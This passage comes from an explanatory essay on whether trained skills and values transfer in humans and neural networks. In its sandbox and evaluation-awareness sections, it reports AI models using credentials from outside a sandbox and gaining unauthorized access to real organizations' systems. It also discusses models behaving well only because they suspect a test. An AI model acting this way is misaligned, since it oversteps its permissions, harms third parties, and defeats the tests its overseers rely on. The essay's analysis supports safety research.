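Training closed 26 to 42 percent of the gap between a model's original score on the trained value and a perfect score, depending on the model and the method. The effects on other values were smaller but often substantial, and some were harmful. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the average improvement on the trained value was 0.33, and the average effect on the others was 0.18, counting gains and losses alike. In the worst case, an effect of −0.79, training on one value removed 79 percent of the model's score on another. A model that had acted on the second value 60 percent of the time would then do so about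 13 percent of the time.

The test requires an assistant to favour one of two values, so a gain for one is usually a loss for the other. The study therefore measures how training changes a model's priorities, and it could not have found the across-the-board improvement that Jagadeesh and colleagues reported.

To predict the effects, Liu and colleagues had each model write replies that supported a value and replies that opposed it. They recorded the model's average internal activity for each set and subtracted one from the other. The result is a list of numbers that gives a direction for the value, and the similarity of two directions is

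similarity = (A · B) ÷ (length of A × length of B).

With only two numbers per value, A might be (4, 3) and B might be (3, 4). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 24. Both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. If B were (−3, 4), the similarity would be zero.

Two values tend to generalize together when the model's activity changes in similar ways as it acts on each of them. How similar their descriptions sound hardly matters. Like Yang and colleagues' estimate for skills, similarity in activity is only a rough guide, since a correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

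When training on one value improved another, training on the second usually improved the first too. A similarity score is the same whichever value comes first, so its maximum correlation with these improvements, 0.89, would have been much lower if improvement had often run in only one direction.

Models of different sizes from different developers showed much the same pattern of which values helped which others, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 when the training method was the same. Correlations between the two methods were only 0.58 to 0.69. The way a developer teaches a value therefore affects which other values it helps, and a result from one method may not hold for another.

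Liu and colleagues also sorted a longer list of 266 values by internal activity and found four groups: supporting users' feelings and relationships; careful reasoning and good work; the welfare of society and of people outside the conversation; and professional conduct and intellectual honesty. The first two groups are separate, which fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warmer models can become less accurate.

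A model may also be less likely to abandon values that belong together. The researchers trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then pressured it to give them up. Models held to their values better when the values in their set had more similar internal activity, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the written descriptions again predicted little.

### Staying inside the sandbox

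Developers test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model from affecting anything outside it. An agent that respects limits should stay inside even when it finds a way out. Anthropic tested this with a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials, such as passwords, or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 percent, and Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent.

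When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

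The launch assessment thus gave little warning of how the model would behave in a different setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is a large improvement, but the test covers only one kind of limit. A model that learned not to use stray passwords might still spend a user's money without permission. To find out whether Mythos 5.2 respects limits more generally, researchers would have to compare the two models on limits unrelated to computer security.

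### When a model suspects a test

Even a varied set of tests would be hard to interpret if the model could tell that they were tests. Hartshorne and May could hide their tests from schoolchildren, but current models often suspect that they are being tested. The blogger cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Investigators looked at the model's internal activity during automated tests, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that awareness "shape a substantive choice". The judge found both in 43 percent of the test records, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

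What matters for safety is how the model's conduct changes when it suspects a test, and cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of this change. A simple formula shows why both are important:

measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b,

where s is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, a is how often it misbehaves in those, and b is how often it misbehaves in the others. If users' real tasks seldom make it suspicious, its rate in ordinary use will be close to b.

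Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it was suspicious in 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios, the measured misbehavior rate of 3.1 percent would imply a rate of about 5.4 percent (3.1 ÷ 0.57) in the rest. If it was suspicious in 90 percent of them, the implied rate would be 31 percent.

The same reasoning applies to the improvement over Mythos 5. Suspicion alone would explain the whole improvement if Mythos 5.2 recognized about 92 percent of the scenarios as tests, behaved perfectly in those, and misbehaved in 39 percent of the others. The 43 percent figure is much lower, but it can't rule this explanation out because it comes from different tests and counts only cases where suspicion affected a choice.

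Suspecting that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A model that believes its target is imaginary has less reason to hold back, so it may behave worse than in ordinary work, and in these cases the harm was real. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as serious.

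A model can suspect that it is being tested without mentioning it, so its writing alone can't show how often this happens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. One partial remedy is to make tests harder to recognize. For one test, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had the model write the next reply. Another remedy is to change only how strongly a model suspects a test and see whether its behavior changes.

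A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts tests of skill less than tests of values. A suspicious model may hide an ability, but suspicion won't help it solve a mathematics problem that it otherwise couldn't. A model with poor values, however, can behave well during a test because it suspects one. If researchers compared how far skills and values transfer using only tests that a model could recognize, they could conclude that its values had transferred well when it had merely recognized each new situation as another test.

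## Whether results about people carry over to neural networks

The transfer ratio was 0.05 or less for memory training in people and 0.36 for mathematics training in a language model. The two figures come from different tasks, tests and amounts of practice, so the gap doesn't show that networks transfer skills better than people do. Several research groups have made fairer comparisons by teaching people and networks the same thing, mostly using simple tasks and networks far smaller than a language model.

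### A Sudoku technique

In *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, Nam and McClelland (2021) taught a Sudoku technique to 271 adults, after screening out people who already knew the game. They gave the participants one worked example and never stated a general rule. The technique relies on the requirement that every row, column and three-by-three box contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. If a row still needs a 3, and all but one of its empty cells share a column or box with a 3 elsewhere in the grid, the 3 must go in the remaining cell.

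Each person then solved 25 practice puzzles, with an explanation after every mistake. The cell to fill was always in the same place, and the answer always came from the same four digits. Finally, 64 test puzzles changed the digits, the position of the cell, and whether the technique applied to a row or a column.

Only 88 people, about a third, learned to solve the puzzles reliably during practice. They usually did so within about ten puzzles, improving in sudden jumps rather than gradually. They handled new digits immediately and the other changes fairly well.

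Nam and McClelland gave the same limited range of puzzles to a network other researchers had designed for Sudoku. It learned much more slowly. It handled new positions perfectly, because its design treats all positions alike, but did not generalize at all to new digits.

The 88 solvers clearly generalized better than the network did, but people in general may not have. If the solvers got 90 percent of the test puzzles right and everyone else got 40 percent, for example, the average for all 271 people would be 56 percent. The network also couldn't read the tutorial. Nam and McClelland treated that as a limitation of neural networks, but language models now follow written instructions, so the contrast applies mainly to the networks of 2021.

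People with more education, especially in high school mathematics, were more likely to become solvers, and most solvers could describe their method. Nam and McClelland suggest that years of schooling teach people to turn an explanation into a rule they can use elsewhere. That would be very broad transfer, but the link between education and solving could also be a selection effect.

### The order of practice

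In an experiment Timo Flesch and colleagues reported in 2018, people learned which pictures of trees to accept in a "north garden" and which in a "south garden". The trees varied in how leafy and branchy they were, and only one of these features mattered in each garden. People who practised one garden at a time did better on a later mixed test than people who had switched between gardens at random.

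Standard networks show the opposite pattern, because learning the second task overwrites the first. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) made two changes to a network to see whether it would learn as people do. First, some units carried over a trace of earlier trials, so frequent switching blurred the signal for the current garden. Second, an additional learning rule strengthened the links between that signal and particular units, which kept the two tasks separate. The modified network learned the tasks one after the other without forgetting the first and, like people, did worse with mixed practice.

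Dekker (2021), in *Training curricula and structured representations in human and machine learning*, found a similar difference in a task that required learning several rules and combining them. People benefited from practising the rules one at a time, but standard networks didn't. Networks built from separate modules were more like people in how the order of practice affected them and how they generalized.

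Newer work has found more similarity between people and networks, even with an ordinary network. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. Sorting by one feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. Each person saw the bugs over 240 trials in one of three orders, and the researchers trained one small network on each person's exact sequence.

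| Order of practice | People who learned the rule and the exceptions, % | Networks that did, % |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, exceptions added gradually | 65 | 51 |
| Mixed throughout | 44 | 41 |
| Many exceptions first, then fewer | 19 | 29 |

With mixed practice, both people and networks began by applying the simple rule to everything, so at first they did worse than chance on the exceptions. The networks resembled people partly because Rubruck and colleagues chose the learning rate and level of internal noise to match people's accuracy. But starting with the rule helped the networks learn exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations of settings the researchers tried.

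A second experiment, with 1,027 people, tested how earlier learning affects later learning. Before the main task, one group practised on different bugs using a rule based on a single feature, and the other used a rule that combined two. Gradual introduction of the exceptions raised the share of people who mastered the main task from 42 to 79 percent in the first group, but only from 51 to 73 percent in the second. The networks also benefited more after single-feature practice, which had left them representing the bugs almost entirely along one dimension, so they had more to recover. When the researchers froze these representations and let only the final step of the network learn, the type of earlier practice no longer mattered.

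### Transfer and interference together

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, had people and networks learn task A, then task B, then return to A. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) reuses the design and describes it in detail. In each task, the learner must place each of six plants on a circular dial, once for summer and once for winter. The winter position is a fixed angle away from the summer one. If the angle is 120 degrees, a plant at 30 degrees in summer belongs at 150 in winter. Task B has new plants, so a learner who does well on its first winter questions has probably carried something over from task A.

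Both people and networks learned the second task, B, more easily when it resembled the first, A, but they then made more errors when they returned to A. Some people, whom Holton and colleagues call "lumpers", showed better transfer and more interference, while others, the "splitters", kept the tasks separate.

Tasks may interfere with each other most when they are partly similar. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports that a network learned faster when two tasks used identical dimensions and had similar structures, but that the tasks interfered when the dimensions were only similar. The brain showed comparable interference. If language models behave the same way, training a model in tact might interfere with its honesty more than training it in chemistry would, because tact and honesty both concern what to tell people.

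These experiments show that people and some networks respond alike to order and similarity. They provide less support for predictions about situations far from training. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can do equally well on their training examples but compute the answers in different ways, and then generalize differently. A person and a network that make the same errors on eight bugs could also differ on a ninth. All the tasks measured skill, so they provide no direct evidence about values.

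### How language models differ from people in these studies

A course of memory training usually lasts about 20 sessions, whereas a large model's training text runs to roughly ten trillion words, which would take a person about 76,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. More practice doesn't necessarily produce more transfer, though. Chess masters practise for some 10,000 hours and gain little outside chess. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that deep learning needs much more data than a person does to develop a given ability, and tends to learn the shallowest version of the ability that fits the data. On that view, the extra training compensates for poor generalization.

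A model's broad training is a better reason to expect wide abilities, but it could help values as well. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that the size and kind of difference between training and a new situation both matter, and that developers should train on more of the situations a system will meet. Broad training favours capabilities over values only as long as developers train skills in more varied settings than they train conduct.

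Another difference from people is that fine-tuning can change weights throughout a network, including those the model uses for other tasks, so narrow training can alter unrelated behaviour. This happened when models were trained on insecure code, and when training a model to imitate mathematics solutions made its e-mails worse. Rubruck and colleagues' results with frozen networks support this explanation, since earlier practice affected later learning only when it could change the network's internal representations. Adults who learn the n-back show no comparable side effects. This suggests that skills and values may both spread further in models than in people, but also that later training can damage them more easily.

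People and models can appear to differ in how well they transfer learning only because their results are scored differently. Suppose training raises scores by 8 percentage points on the trained task and 2 points on a distant one. The transfer ratio is 0.25 in percentage points, the unit used in most of the model experiments. But if people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on the trained task and 20 on the distant one, the gains are 0.8 and 0.1 standard deviations, and the ratio is 0.125. Psychologists also average over everyone who took the course, while AI companies release the models that turned out well. Scoring in percentage points and selecting successful models both make models look better at transfer than they would under the rules of a psychology experiment.

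### If human skills stay local, AI skills may too

In a 2025 online discussion about a model that writes extremely fast code for graphics chips, one participant suggested that some or many beliefs about AI follow from beliefs about where human expertise comes from. The model's coding skill might work like a narrow tool attached to it, or the model might be able to apply much of that skill to a distant field after a little practice. People who think human experts learn mostly by transferring ideas between fields will find the second possibility more natural.

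Another participant replied that much apparent transfer may just be intelligence, since selecting people who are brilliant at one subject also selects quick learners. Researchers can avoid this selection effect with models by training identical copies on different subjects, as Yin and colleagues did.

One reassuring argument is that AI skills, like human skills, will mostly stay close to where they were learned, so a system will not suddenly become competent in fields far outside its training. Ruthenis reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. He thinks people generalize much better than current systems do, so he finds it hard to picture current methods producing a system that kills everyone.

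An AI system might become dangerous without far transfer, contrary to what the reassuring argument assumes. A model trained on most fields could combine fairly local skills, as one did when it read the Enigma message. The argument also concerns only capabilities, and a model's values could generalize even less widely than its capabilities do.

### If values are like skills and intelligence is like learning

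The same evidence about people can also strengthen the worry. People don't carry chess skill into arithmetic, but they can learn chess, arithmetic and thousands of other things. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, recommends judging a system's generality by how much it learns rather than how much it knows. Mice can learn mazes, for example, but people can also learn to build rockets. In *Sharp left turn discourse*, Byrnes similarly expects a future AI system to be able to judge whether ideas in any field make sense, because people can.

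Suppose an AI system's general ability resembles the human capacity to learn, while its trained values resemble particular human skills. The ability would then carry over to almost any situation, but the values would carry over only to situations similar to those in which developers taught them. Soares predicts something close to this in *A central AI alignment problem*.

The comparison is uneven because one side is a capacity to learn skills and the other is values already learned. A system that learns quickly could also learn new values quickly, much as someone who moves abroad picks up local manners. Soares would reply that the system may not want to adopt the values its developers intend. That is a separate argument about what corrects a system's aims, and the finding that chess lessons don't improve arithmetic doesn't support it.

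The evidence that trained values behave like local skills is also mixed. Refusals learned in conversation weakened when models worked as agents, but rewarding good conduct in conversations about health improved a model's conduct on most unrelated tests.

Both people and neural networks tend to learn simple rules. Bushnaq argues that this tendency makes skill likely to generalize, because the world is in a sense simple, but that it helps values generalize much less. The simplest rule that fits people's ratings of a model's answers may not be the value the raters had in mind.

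Rubruck and colleagues' bug-sorting experiment illustrates on a small scale how this could happen. A learner who follows only the simple rule gets 75 percent of the mixed practice right and fails on every exception. If agreeable answers were also honest in three-quarters of a model's training examples, the model could learn to be agreeable and then mislead people when the two conflict. The experiment suggests that adding more and more of these conflicting cases might help. It is unclear whether that would work for values in a large language model, since sorting bugs involves no temptation and the network had only 32 internal units.

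### Whether people generalize well at all

Bushnaq's essay grew out of an online exchange in August 2026. One participant complained that many plans for making AI safe include a step in which good behaviour somehow carries over to situations far from training. Another asked whether people might also be hopelessly bad at handling unfamiliar situations, and have just rarely had to face them. If so, researchers should look for plans that don't rely on a special human ability to generalize. If people do have such an ability, it might be worth finding out how it works.

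The human research supports a middle position. People seem to be better at learning quickly from a few examples than at applying old knowledge to distant problems. They seldom apply a distant analogy without a hint, but a third of Nam and McClelland's participants learned a technique from one example and about ten puzzles.

The same participant thought that language models had probably already learned a lot about human values from their training text, though inefficiently, but might not act on it. A more efficient learner would still be useful because it would need fewer training examples, so developers could check each one more carefully. At two minutes each, checking 10,000 examples takes about 333 hours, while checking 100 takes a little over three. Efficiency would not by itself make the model act on what it had learned, but the training examples would contain fewer mistakes.

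### If the human record is about something else

A third response is that most transfer experiments gave short courses to people whose minds had already formed, so the results are weak evidence about a network trained from scratch. Sutskever's doubt that pre-training has any human counterpart gives some support to this response. The nearest equivalent would be a whole upbringing, which psychologists cannot study in a controlled experiment because they cannot deprive a control group of one.

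This is persuasive for pre-training but gives too little weight to the rest of the evidence. Chess masters train for a long time, and schooling begins in childhood and lasts for years. In the Scottish data, schooling seemed to improve particular skills without raising the general factor.

Fine-tuning has a much closer human counterpart, since both involve teaching something narrow to a learner that already knows a great deal. The human research correctly suggests that effects will usually weaken with distance from the training task and that surface cues will matter. But it is a poor guide to the size of the effects, since nobody who knew only the memory-training results would have expected emergent misalignment. Researchers can measure these effects directly by fine-tuning models, so they have little need to estimate them from human studies.
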